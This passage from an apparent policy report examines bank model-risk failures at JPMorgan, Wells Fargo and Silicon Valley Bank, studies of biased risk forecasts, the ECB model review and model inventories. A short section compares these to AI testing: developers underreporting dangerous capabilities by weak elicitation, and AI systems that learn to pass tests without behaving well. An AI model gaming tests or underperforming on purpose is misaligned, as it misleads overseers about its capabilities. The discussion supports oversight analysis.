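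The OCC also missed an opportunity at the time of the model change, when it received copies of internal emails about it from JPMorgan but asked no questions. JPMorgan did not submit the model for the OCC's approval. Approval was required only for models used to calculate regulatory capital, and JPMorgan intended this one for daily risk management and public filings. The OCC later decided that the bank should have sought approval anyway. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2014) concluded that the Federal Reserve Board should also improve its supervisory processes because of the case.

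The 2026 definition would cover the model. A broader definition would not have helped, because the people whose job was to challenge the model already had it. The scope of the mandatory approval rule did matter, because the rule applied to models based on their official purpose, and the purpose JPMorgan gave for this one meant it did not go to the OCC for approval.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

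The Wells Fargo error involved much simpler mathematics and harmed customers more directly. The bank used an underwriting tool to decide whether homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for easier terms. The tool overestimated one of its inputs, the attorneys' fees for a foreclosure, so it rejected some people who qualified.

In August 2018 the bank disclosed that it had denied or failed to offer modifications to about 625 customers who qualified, and had completed foreclosures in about 400 of those cases, AP (2018) reported. Three months later it raised the figures to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures because an expanded internal review had found a related error, according to WFAE (2018), a public radio station in Charlotte. The bank corrected the first error on October 2, 2015. The full period affected ran from March 15, 2010, to April 30, 2018, when new controls took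 effect, Fortune (2018) reported.

The bank fixed one mistake in a fee calculation and left a related one in place for another two and a half years. It also waited almost three years after the first fix to tell the public. It set aside $8 million for the customers affected, or $12,800 each on the original count of 625. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a page by a law firm that was suing the bank over auto insurance, suggested this might be too little.

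Wells Fargo maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). The error probably did not cause all 545 foreclosures, since some homeowners who get easier terms still fall behind again and lose their homes. But all 545 customers had qualified for help and did not get it, and it would be surprising if help had made no difference to any of them.

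The error would have been hard to notice from the results. An overestimated fee changes the decision only for people close to the cutoff, so the overall rejection rate might hardly change. And when a rejected homeowner loses the house, it can look as if the person could not have kept up the payments. The car-loan model has a similar problem, since the bank never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, but here the available evidence is also misleading. Still, someone could easily have checked the tool's fees directly, without statistics, by comparing them with the correct ones in a few dozen foreclosures.

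It is not clear whether anyone was supposed to do this. When Wells Fargo announced the error, it did not disclose whether the tool was on its model inventory, whether anyone had validated it, or whether any employee had objected. It is also unclear when bank examiners found out. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer regulator, ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over a range of abuses. The bureau found that Wells Fargo had wrongly denied thousands of mortgage modifications over at least seven years, and had known of the problem for years before addressing it. Those thousands may include denials not caused by the fee errors, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the bank's figure of 870. If the bank did know for years, however, the difficulty of seeing the error does not fully explain why it lasted.

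The tool would probably fall outside the 2026 definition of a model, which excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. It added up fees and compared the total with a program's rules. If it also estimated the chance that a homeowner would default again, that part would count as a model, but a validator could examine the estimate without checking the fees. The older definition was broader, but it also referred to estimates based on theories and assumptions, so Wells Fargo might have argued in 2011 that a fee calculation did not qualify.

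### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. It was the 16th-largest US bank, but its failure was the third largest in the country's history by nominal assets, as Tarullo notes. The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank. One episode in the review concerns a single assumption in a model.

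A bank's estimate of how rising interest rates would affect it depends on how long it assumes customers will keep their deposits there. Deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank when market rates rise, because replacing the money would cost more. The longer the deposits stay, the more this gain offsets the bank's losses on bonds.

A hypothetical example shows how much a bank's estimated loss can depend on what it assumes about its deposits. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of capital, and its bonds lose 5 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. If rates rise by 2 points, the bonds lose $10 billion. If the bank assumes that its deposits behave like a two-year loan at a fixed rate, it gains about 2 percent of the deposits' value per point. That gain is $3.6 billion, so the estimated net loss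 is $6.4 billion. If the bank instead assumes that the deposits behave like a four-year loan, the gain doubles to $7.2 billion and the estimated net loss falls to $2.8 billion, even though the bank has sold no bonds. If all the depositors leave at once, the gain disappears and the loss on the bonds uses up the bank's capital.

In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank changed a model that showed more interest-rate risk than the bank's own limits allowed. The bank assumed that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk. It had a consultant's study of its deposits to support this, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers judged the change poorly supported because much of the money had arrived recently, the bank had little deposit history to rely on, and customers tend to move deposits sooner when rates rise.

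The bank knew about this model, since it used the results to measure itself against limits. It is less clear how thoroughly anyone validated the new assumption before the bank adopted it. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. In November 2022, seven months after the change and four months before the failure, examiners objected to the bank's management of interest-rate risk in a formal finding. Tarullo treats the bank as a case in which supervision failed even by an intuitive standard, and says reviews found shortcomings that lasted several years under appointees of both parties.

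A more thorough validation might still have missed the main danger. Michael Hsu, who was acting head of the OCC when the bank failed, wrote for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that banks and supervisors had been sorting deposits into the wrong categories, such as core versus non-core and retail versus wholesale. Government insurance coverage was the distinction that mattered in March 2023, because uninsured customers were the ones who rushed to withdraw their money. A validator who used the usual categories could have checked the bank's assumption carefully and still approved it.

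The changed assumption removed a limit breach that would have given managers a reason to act. It did not cause the losses on the bonds, and the bank might have kept the bonds anyway. The 2026 guidance would clearly cover this model, because the model is complex and the bank was several times larger than the $30 billion guideline.

### What the three cases have in common

The table sets the cases side by side. "Not disclosed" means that the bank did not give the answer when it announced the error.

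| Question | JPMorgan | Wells Fargo | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bank have the model on its list? | Validators knew of the model but had not tested one component | Not disclosed | The bank used it to monitor its own limits |
| Did anyone validate it? | Yes, in a hurry and with conditions that the office never met | Not disclosed | Unclear for the new assumption |
| Who objected? | Validators raised problems, then approved it | Not disclosed | Examiners, seven months later |
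| What did supervisors know at the time? | The OCC had emails about the change | Unclear | Enough to issue a finding before the failure |
| Would the 2026 definition cover it? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank cases have the most in common. In both, a model showed that the bank had exceeded a limit, and staff changed the model while leaving the risky positions in place. Both changes had some justification. JPMorgan's old model had looked too cautious, and Silicon Valley Bank had its consultant's study. A rule against bad faith would not easily prevent this sort of failure, because the people involved may sincerely believe that the new number is better. An outsider can check the timing and direction of a change more easily than the motive for it. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any model change that substantially lowers a bank's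 measured risk, and the same test would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption.

A complete model inventory would have done little for JPMorgan or Silicon Valley Bank. Both banks knew about the models that gave them misleading results, but they had nobody able and willing to insist on better answers. The evidence for this is strong at JPMorgan, where examiners documented it across dozens of models, and weaker at Silicon Valley Bank.

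Wells Fargo's tool was simple enough for a bank to treat as clerical software, yet hundreds of people's homes depended on it. Like the car-loan model, it would fall below a compute threshold. Rules that cover models based on their consequences would include it, but only if someone noticed the tool and understood what depended on it. One case cannot show how many such tools exist or how often a validator would find the mistakes in them.

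### Models that somebody corrected

The JPMorgan case also includes an example of challenge that partly worked. Besides value at risk, the bank calculated a comprehensive risk measure, which estimated, at 99 percent confidence, how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. A central team ran this model outside the traders' control. In early March 2012 the team reported that the estimate for the investment office's portfolio had risen from $3.1 billion to $6.3 billion in less than seven weeks. A senior risk manager in the office told a colleague that the numbers looked like "garbage."

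The traders tried to get the method changed, as they had with value at risk, but this time they met resistance. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who headed the team, replied that his model had not changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. The bank kept the model, though it let Hagan divide the existing positions between two trading books in whatever way produced the lowest capital requirement. But Venkatakrishnan lacked the standing to stop the trading, and by the time he persuaded the head of the investment office that the estimate was sound, the traders had already made some of their most damaging trades.

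The $6.3 billion estimate seems to have been too low, if anything, although Levin's letter for the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs presents it as accurate because the portfolio went on to lose about that much. Losses should exceed a correct estimate at 99 percent confidence in only 1 year in 100, yet the portfolio lost almost the full amount in 2012, a fairly calm year for credit markets. Part of the loss may have come from positions the traders added after the team calculated the estimate. The estimate was still an excellent reason to pause and investigate.

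The corrections all came after most of the damage. In May 2012, the bank went back to its old value-at-risk model, which raised the average value at risk it had given investors for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million (GlobalCapital, *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*). The OCC made JPMorgan recalculate and increase its risk-weighted assets. In JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the bank announced changes to how it governed models and more systematic reports to its directors on significant model risks. It also disclosed consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC.

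Backtesting led to a more routine correction at the same bank in 2025. In the second quarter, its trading losses twice exceeded its regulatory value at risk, bringing the total to six exceptions in nine months. This triggered the first increase in its capital multiplier in three years and added $4.1 billion to its risk-weighted assets, according to *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*. The rule ties the multiplier to the number of exceptions, so examiners did not have to persuade traders that an increase was warranted.

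It is harder to tell whether the model was wrong. If the days were independent, an accurate model would produce six or more exceptions in 250 days about 4 percent of the time. They were probably not independent, because new US tariffs had just set off six weeks of extreme volatility. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that exceptions across US banks reached their highest level since 2021, and that Goldman Sachs had two in the quarter totaling $295 million. The higher multiplier made JPMorgan hold more capital against its trading risk, which is useful whether a poor model or an unusual market caused the exceptions, but it did not repair the model.

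### Why prevented failures rarely get a report

These corrections are public because the Senate subcommittee obtained confidential OCC letters and published extracts, and because backtesting exceptions appear in regulatory disclosures. Usually, when a validator rejects a bad model, the bank has no reason to announce it and supervisors keep what they learn confidential.

This makes case reports a poor guide to how well validation works. Imagine two banks that each develop 50 seriously flawed models. Validators at the first bank catch 45 of them, and validators at the second catch 5. If each missed model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a public disaster, the first bank can expect an average of 0.5 disasters and the second 4.5. But an investigator who studies one disaster at either bank will find a flawed model that the validators let through. To learn that the first bank's validators were nine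 times as effective, the investigator would also have to know how many flawed models each bank had developed and how many it had stopped.

The same difficulty affects the apparent causes. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model in a hurry and on conditions that nobody enforced, but this is a weaker explanation for the failure than it seems if banks approve most of their models this way and nearly all of them work well enough. Investigators also tend to look hardest for faults where they know something went wrong.

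The failures that get thorough reports are also unrepresentative. A Senate investigation produced a 300-page report on JPMorgan's loss, with emails and transcripts of phone calls, even though the loss fell on shareholders and the bank still earned a record $21.3 billion that year. Wells Fargo's error may have caused hundreds of families to lose their homes, and the bank disclosed it in a few sentences of a securities filing. The public therefore knows more about large trading losses at famous banks than about small errors that harm many people with little power to demand an inquiry.

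JPMorgan's 40 disapproved models are a rare example of cases that usually go unreported. The bank evidently often used models against its validators' advice, yet none of those 40 led to a public disaster comparable to the whale trades. The validators had approved the new model behind those trades. This record doesn't show that their judgment was worthless, since some of the 40 may have understated risk in ways that never came to matter, and the validators may have been right to object to all of them. Assessing their judgment would require comparing each model's forecasts with what happened, including the forecasts of models that were never reported publicly.

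## Statistical studies of how accurate supervised models are

Economists have compared the forecasts of two kinds of bank model with outcomes: value-at-risk models for trading, and models that estimate a borrower's chance of default. Regulators let large banks use both to calculate their own capital requirements, so banks and supervisors keep records of the forecasts. Unlike case reports, these records include models that worked.

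The studies give good evidence that supervised models had errors, and a large European review shows that supervisors found many of them. There is much less evidence that supervision made models more accurate, which is what a government considering the method would most want to know.

### Trading forecasts in calm and turbulent markets

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001), by Berkowitz and O'Brien, was the first detailed study of trading models in use. They obtained daily trading results and value-at-risk forecasts from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 through March 2000. If the forecasts were accurate, losses would exceed them on 1 day in 100.

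For comparison, the researchers made their own forecasts with a GARCH model, a standard method that predicts tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility. It used only each bank's past daily profits and losses, while the banks' models used detailed data on their current holdings, which could run to tens of thousands of positions. The table totals the results for the six banks.

| Period | Exceptions expected | Banks' models | GARCH model |
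|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 1998 (385 bank-days) | 3.9 | 14 | 20 |
| All other days (3,255 bank-days) | 32.6 | 2 | 23 |
| Total | 36.4 | 16 | 43 |

The banks' models overstated risk most of the time and understated it when markets were in turmoil. Of the 16 exceptions, 14 fell in the three months from August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. Those months made up about a tenth of the data. At one bank, three losses exceeded the forecasts by an average of more than three standard deviations of the bank's daily results.

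The GARCH model came closer to the intended rate of exceptions overall, and its average forecast was lower at five of the six banks, so those banks could have held less capital. It also adjusted faster when the turmoil began. At four of the five banks that had exceptions, its forecasts rose by 80 to 250 percent, while the banks' own forecasts changed by between −20 and +30 percent. But nearly half of its exceptions also fell in those three months, and formal tests did not clearly show that either method was better. The GARCH model also had some advantage, because for the first 165 days the researchers fitted it to the same days it was forecasting. Even so, the banks' models used far more information and should have been much more accurate.

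Part of the banks' caution came from accounting. Their trading results included fees that the models left out, which made losses look smaller relative to the forecasts. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average trading profit, the average exception rate rose to about 1 percent, although the rates at the three most cautious banks hardly changed. Some banks also added up the risks of separate portfolios as if all would have their worst day together. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that banks were also cautious because supervisors penalize a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few.

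*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern in the next crisis. It studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis that began in 2007. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1 percent. But almost all the exceptions came during the crisis, because the models were too cautious for years and then underestimated risk. One reason is that the banks estimated market movements from about three years of past data on average, so a calm past kept the estimates low after conditions changed.

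The models' forecasts still predicted the next day's volatility better than the simple benchmarks did, although GARCH was better at setting a level that losses would rarely exceed. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, added the years after the crisis and found that the banks' models had gone back to overstating risk.

### The reward for a low estimate

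A lower risk estimate can reduce the capital a bank must hold. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold capital worth 10 percent of them, or $5 billion. If a new model cuts risk-weighted assets by a fifth, the bank needs only $4 billion. It can pay the other $1 billion to shareholders or use it to support more lending. The penalty for understating risk comes later, if at all, because losses must first exceed forecasts often enough for a supervisor to act. A bank that is short of capital has the most to gain from understating risk, since investors charge weak banks a high price for new money.

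Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks respond to this incentive, using 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their method works because if a bank in trouble took bigger risks, an accurate value-at-risk model would report a higher figure, and losses would still exceed it on only 1 day in 100. Extra exceptions therefore suggest that the forecast is wrong, whatever the level of risk.

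When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, a large effect given the sample average of 0.54 per quarter. The researchers compared each bank with its own average and allowed for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, so the result does not simply reflect some banks being worse at modeling or markets being volatile. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the effect was 4.35 extra exceptions.

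Begley and colleagues estimated that a bank whose capital was one standard deviation below an honest bank's would report a value at risk about 20 percent too low. Underreporting probably saved most banks a modest amount of capital. In 2008 the capital charge based on value at risk averaged 4.1 percent of a bank's core capital, so avoiding a fifth of it would save a bit less than 1 percent of core capital. At the bank with the largest trading business relative to its capital, the charge was 13.3 percent, so the saving would be about 2.7 percent.

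It is harder to show that banks understated risk on purpose. A bad model might cause a bank to lose money, which would reduce its capital, and then go on producing exceptions. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation using the zones that regulators apply to backtests. A bank in the green zone has more reason to be careful than one in the amber zone, which already faces extra scrutiny.

Banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters, which were heading for the amber zone, averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the first group had worse models. The gap remained among banks closer to the boundary, which makes this explanation less likely, but the amber group contained just 24 observations. The researchers also found that reported risk responded less to past market volatility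 when a bank's capital was low, which hints that banks were choosing convenient assumptions. There is fairly strong evidence that trading forecasts got worse as capital ran short, but weaker evidence that banks intended this.

### Estimates of whether borrowers will default

Loan models are harder to check because defaults are slow and rare. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing what different banks reported about the same loan at the same time. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks, called a syndicate, and US regulators collect each large bank's estimate of the chance that the company will default. The data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans from the second quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2013.

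Banks with less capital tended to report lower chances of default. Estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as 1 percentage point, in a sample where the median estimate was 0.7 percent. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change risk-weighted assets by a third. The tendency was stronger for bigger loans, riskier borrowers and privately held companies, which outsiders know less about. A low estimate on those loans would save the most capital or be hardest to dispute.

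An innocent explanation is that more optimistic banks also choose to hold less capital. Plosser and Santos addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time and by looking at interest rates. If low-capital banks sincerely believed their estimates, those estimates should explain the rates they charged about as well as other banks' estimates explained theirs. They explained less, a result the researchers repeated in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). This suggests that the estimates low-capital banks reported to regulators left out some of what the banks knew about their borrowers.

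The study cannot show which bank was right, because it compared each estimate with the median for the syndicate instead of with actual defaults. On average, only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan. If two banks report 1 percent and 2 percent, the median is 1.5 percent, and each appears to be off by half a point even if one of them is exactly right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, so low estimates would not reduce their required capital until later.

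*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares banks' predictions with actual defaults. German banks moved their loan portfolios in stages from standard capital rules to rules based on their own models, which supervisors had to approve, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 5 to 10 defaults per 1,000 loans.

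The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, yet banks held less capital against them. A recession could make any bank's estimates look too low, but it would not by itself explain this difference. The comparison could still mislead if the kinds of loans that banks moved to the model-based rules first were about to become riskier. But the published study also found more underreporting at banks that gained more from it, which is hard to explain by bad luck.

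In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. Their evidence supports this for rules that let a bank's own estimate set its requirement, but it is much less relevant to whether someone should check the bank's other models. A bank that uses the car-loan model only to choose borrowers loses money if the model understates defaults, so it has a good reason to want accuracy. The studies cover the models that banks had the strongest reason to bias, so the rest of a bank's inventory may not be equally distorted.

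### Where AI tests create a similar reward

The closest parallel in AI is a capability threshold when the developer runs the test. If a low score on a test of help with biological weapons spares the developer expensive safeguards or a delayed release, the developer benefits from it much as a bank benefits from a low risk estimate. Without falsifying anything, a developer can stop testing early or make little effort to draw out what the model can do, just as a bank can estimate risk using data from a calm period. The bank studies suggest that outsiders should look hardest at results from developers under financial pressure or racing a competitor, although nobody has shown that the same pattern holds in AI.

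AI developers that understate risk may also be less likely to be found out than banks. A trading model makes a forecast every day, so a bank that understates risk can expect some exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the forecast. A developer that wrongly reports that its model cannot help build a weapon may never discover the error, or may discover it only through a disaster.

Some AI tests have no such reward. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool before buying it wants to find the tool's faults if the hospital would suffer the consequences of its mistakes. A bank wants its fraud detector to catch fraud for the same reason. A developer looking for bugs before release also has little reason to fool itself if the results don't determine whether it can release the model. In tests of ordinary skills, such as programming, developers are tempted to exaggerate what their models can do because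 high scores attract customers, while they have reasons to play down other abilities.

Theory only partly supports keeping a test secret to stop developers from preparing for it. Zhao (2023) modeled a regulator deciding whether to show banks the models it uses to assess them. Disclosure helps banks understand how their assets would perform, but it also helps banks with bad assets adjust their reports to get a good assessment. The regulator does best by disclosing its models when the assessment rule is more likely to induce manipulation and keeping them secret otherwise. This is a mathematical argument about banks, and it would need testing before anyone applied it to AI.

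AI can also complicate incentives inside a firm. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) argued that regulators have traditionally had to influence only the financial institution, but that an AI system making decisions adds a second party. The threat of prison or a lost bonus does not deter the system. Developers can still reward and penalize it during training, but if they reward it for passing tests, it may learn to pass them without learning to behave well elsewhere.

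### What European supervisors found when they looked

In 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began reviewing the models they used to calculate capital. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the teams recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30 percent of them severe. Supervisors had already approved these models, and each bank was supposed to have its own validators.

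Severe problems were common in some areas. About 60 percent of the market-risk investigations found at least one severe problem with how the bank calculated value at risk. Among investigations of models for loans to households and small businesses, 67 percent found a severe problem with the estimated chance of default. Of those that examined the estimated loss after a default, 95 percent found a severe problem with that estimate. These percentages probably overstate how bad loan models were in general, because the ECB investigated the ones that mattered most or seemed to be performing poorly.

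Some findings were not errors in the ordinary sense, because they concerned missing documentation or arose from national authorities interpreting the rules differently. The ECB gives a simplified example in which a growing bank has 25 defaults among 500 borrowers in its first year and 55 among 2,400 in its seventh. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly default rates, which gives 3.1 percent. Several banks had instead divided all their defaults by the total number of borrowers across the years, which in this example gives 2.7 percent. This correctly measures the default rate for all the years combined, but it gives more weight to recent years, when the bank had more customers and a smaller share of them defaulted, so it would understate risk if bad years returned.

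The ECB expected the restrictions it imposed and the model changes it approved during the review to raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent of the total for the models it investigated. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, that would require another €22 billion of capital. Banks' core capital ratios fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points, equivalent to a drop from 14 percent to about 13.3 percent.

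In its press release, the ECB explained this drop by saying that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated." The full report supports a weaker conclusion. For some loans to large companies, so few borrowers default that the ECB could not tell how wrong a bank's estimates were, so it imposed a standard minimum value. The resulting increase in capital reflects both errors that investigators found and caution where the ECB could not measure the error. The total also includes the effects of model changes that banks had requested, and the ECB based its estimates on data from the start of each investigation.

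The review also suggests a limit on how many models a supervisor can examine closely. The ECB covered nearly all the trading models, used by 31 banks, and counterparty-risk models, used by 8, but there were too many loan models to review them all. The project was the largest its banking supervisors had ever undertaken and took more than four years, even though it covered only models that determine capital. A government could ask AI developers and users to list every consequential system, but it should not expect its own staff to investigate them all in this depth.

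### Whether supervision made the models more accurate

The ECB's review led some banks to improve their models before investigators arrived, withdraw requests to use new ones, or go back to simpler methods. Banks also had to fix the problems the ECB identified, usually within a year or two. Many of these changes probably reduced errors, but the ECB did not test this by comparing the revised models' forecasts with later defaults.

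The ECB simulated the effect of its restrictions and found that banks' estimates of losses on loans to large companies would become more alike. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because many of the restrictions were minimum values. If several banks have to replace their low estimates with the same minimum, their estimates will agree more whether or not the minimum is accurate.

None of these studies measures the effect of SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance. Berkowitz and O'Brien's data ended a decade before it, and it did not cover the German banks or the ECB's review. Most of Plosser and Santos's data came from after April 2011, so their results show that large US banks still disagreed about the same borrowers after the guidance was issued, but not whether they would have disagreed more without it.

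Begley and colleagues' figures don't show that SR 11-7 made banks' models more accurate. The average number of exceptions fell from 1.52 per quarter in 2007–2009 to 0.15 in 2010–2013, but it was only 0.09 in 2002–2006, before the guidance existed. The sample also included European and Canadian banks. Markets were calmer after 2009, and the end of the crisis is enough to explain the fall.

A study of SR 11-7 would need similar banks that came under the guidance at different times. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, six years after the Federal Reserve and the OCC, so researchers could compare forecasts at banks with different supervisors before and after that year. The comparison would understate the effect if FDIC-supervised banks had already copied the practice from their competitors. Researchers could also use the 2026 revision, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.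 They could follow banks slightly above and below that size and see whose forecasts deteriorate. They would need confidential supervisory data and, for loan models, several years of defaults.

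## What happens when institutions try to list every consequential model

Nobody can validate a model they don't know about. US banks have been trying to list all their models since 2011. More recently, governments have tried to list the AI systems used in public agencies and to make employers disclose the ones they use in hiring. The banks' lists are long and growing, while the governments' efforts have left obvious gaps.

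### How many models banks list

Risk.net's *Model Risk* (2026), a benchmarking study of 44 banks, found that some model risk teams managed just 25 to 74 models, while one US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system had between 2,500 and 4,999. The teams with short lists included "the odd superregional," a large US bank that operates across several states. A superregional's smaller size alone would hardly explain a list at least 30 times shorter, so it probably also counts models differently. For example, one bank might enter a family of loan models once, while another might enter each region's version separately.

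Other surveys suggest that a typical list is much shorter than the longest ones. In 2024 RMA, a bankers' association for risk management, surveyed 100 risk leaders and found an average of 175 quantitative models. *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking*, published by Moody's, surveyed 79 model risk leaders in January and February 2026. Many of their banks had fewer than 50 models, but about a fifth of the commercial banks and most of the investment banks had around 1,000 or more.

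Every bank in the Moody's survey said its number of models had grown over the past two years, and 17 percent of the investment banks reported growth of more than 50 percent. Moody's sells software for managing models, so it has an interest in describing the problem as large. Some of the growth comes from banks listing things they had previously ignored, such as tools for compliance and fraud detection, so a bank's list can get longer even if it uses no more models than before.

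### Who checks them

Banks say their staffing has not kept up. *ProSight’s Model Risk Survey Highlights Core Principles, Challenges As Focus, Regulation Shift* (2026), from ProSight Financial Association, reports that respondents at US banks of all sizes had fewer people than they needed, though it gives no sample size. Asked what stopped them from expanding validation, 69 percent named cost and 55 percent named a shortage of talent.

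McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* found that European banks' validation volumes had risen by more than 10 percent in a year, and that about 80 percent of the banks expected more models to need validation the following year. Nearly all of McKinsey's percentages are consistent with a sample of 28 banks, and if that is the sample size, a few different answers could change them noticeably. Risk.net, whose sample includes US and European banks, reports that model risk teams are taking on more AI work without additional resources.

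If validations grew by 10 percent a year and staff numbers stayed the same, each validation would get 38 percent less time after five years. McKinsey estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30 to 50 percent, which would roughly make up for this. But McKinsey sells advice to banks, and the time saved only helps if the automated checks find as many faults as people did.

Purchased models add to the work, and a bank can list a vendor's model while still knowing little about it. In ProSight's survey, 88 percent of respondents said their banks outsourced some part of developing or running models, but only 2 percent said vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very or extremely well. Over three years, 96 percent of banks had not ended any vendor relationship because of poor model risk management.

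### Does covering everything spread scrutiny too thin?

Banks have complained for years that they waste effort on minor models. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, from Risk.net's 2026 study, reports that banks are using scarce staff to validate such models. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, has asked regulators to narrow the 2011 guidance. It doesn't want low-risk AI tools, or those that only give advice, to be covered automatically, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

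The complaint has some merit, since more than 80 percent of the banks in RMA's survey formally reviewed their moderate- and low-risk models every year. But the usual reply is that a bank can list a minor model without doing much else to it, and many banks already do this. About 30 percent of ProSight's respondents did not validate their lowest-risk models at all.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a bank has 3,000 models, a full validation takes one person ten weeks, and each validator works 45 weeks a year. Fully validating every model every year would take 30,000 weeks of work, or 667 people. Now suppose the bank sorts its models into tiers:

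- It fully validates 300 top-tier models every two years, which takes 1,500 weeks a year.
- It gives 900 middle-tier models a five-week validation every four years, which takes 1,125 weeks a year.
- It spends half a day a year on each of the other 1,800, which takes 180 weeks.

The total is about 2,800 weeks, or 62 people. Dropping the 1,800 minor models from the list altogether would save only four of them.

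The size of the top tier matters far more. In RMA's survey, banks' models were split almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk. If this bank put 1,000 models in each tier and kept the same schedule, it would need 141 people. Tiering is therefore a good answer to the complaint only if a bank is willing to call most of its models unimportant. That gives both busy validators and model owners a reason to rate a model too low.

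People inside the same bank can disagree about SR 11-7. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an opinion piece from Risk.net, describes the Bank Policy Institute's campaign to scrap the guidance and the alarm this caused among model risk managers at the institute's member banks. Those managers have jobs to protect, but they also told Risk.net anonymously that their warnings rarely led to urgent action unless regulators stepped in, which is consistent with what happened at JPMorgan in 2012.

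### Where banks put generative AI

Many banks now list their AI systems separately from their other models. In ProSight's survey, the share of respondents whose banks did so rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in 2026. A change in who answered may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it, because the increase is so large. ProSight carried out the survey before SR 26-2 excluded generative AI in April 2026, so banks had started separating AI from other models before the agencies did.

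The list a bank puts a system on affects whether anyone tests it. Among ProSight's respondents, 87 percent said their banks at least sometimes validated AI systems classified as models. But 42 percent said their banks never validated AI on a separate list, and 60 percent said the same of AI classified as a non-model tool. The systems on the separate lists may be less important on average, since only 29 percent of respondents had any AI in continuous use under settled controls. Still, a bank could move a system from the model inventory to an AI list and truthfully say it had recorded the system, while greatly reducing the chance that anyone would test it.

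European banks have updated their policies for generative AI faster than they have built ways to test it. McKinsey found that 29 percent had updated their model governance to cover generative AI, and 18 percent had specific standards for validating it. Only 4 percent had dedicated validation tools, which in a sample of 28 would be one bank.

Records of what these systems do are also patchy. About a third of banks in the Risk.net study kept no logs for generative AI models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Roughly half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or after something had gone wrong. Only one bank, a specialist European lender, said it recorded and reviewed every prompt and output.

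Generative AI also makes it harder to decide what should count as one entry. A bank might use the same language model to summarize meetings, answer customers and draft credit reports. If the bank lists the model once, with one risk rating, the rating will be wrong for some uses. McKinsey recommends listing and rating each use separately, which is sensible but makes the list longer.

### What official reviewers found inside financial firms

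Surveys depend on what banks say about themselves. Officials can look at the banks' documents, but they publish much less detail. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many of the banks managed their AI models satisfactorily, but some had rated AI and machine-learning models as low risk, so those banks might check the models less often and govern them less strictly.

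The banks explained the low ratings to the OCC, which recommended that they also consider risks to their reputation, operations and legal compliance. Otherwise a bank might rate the car-loan model as low risk even if it turned down many good applicants. The OCC issued no formal notices in this review, though it had issued 17 related to AI since fiscal year 2020.

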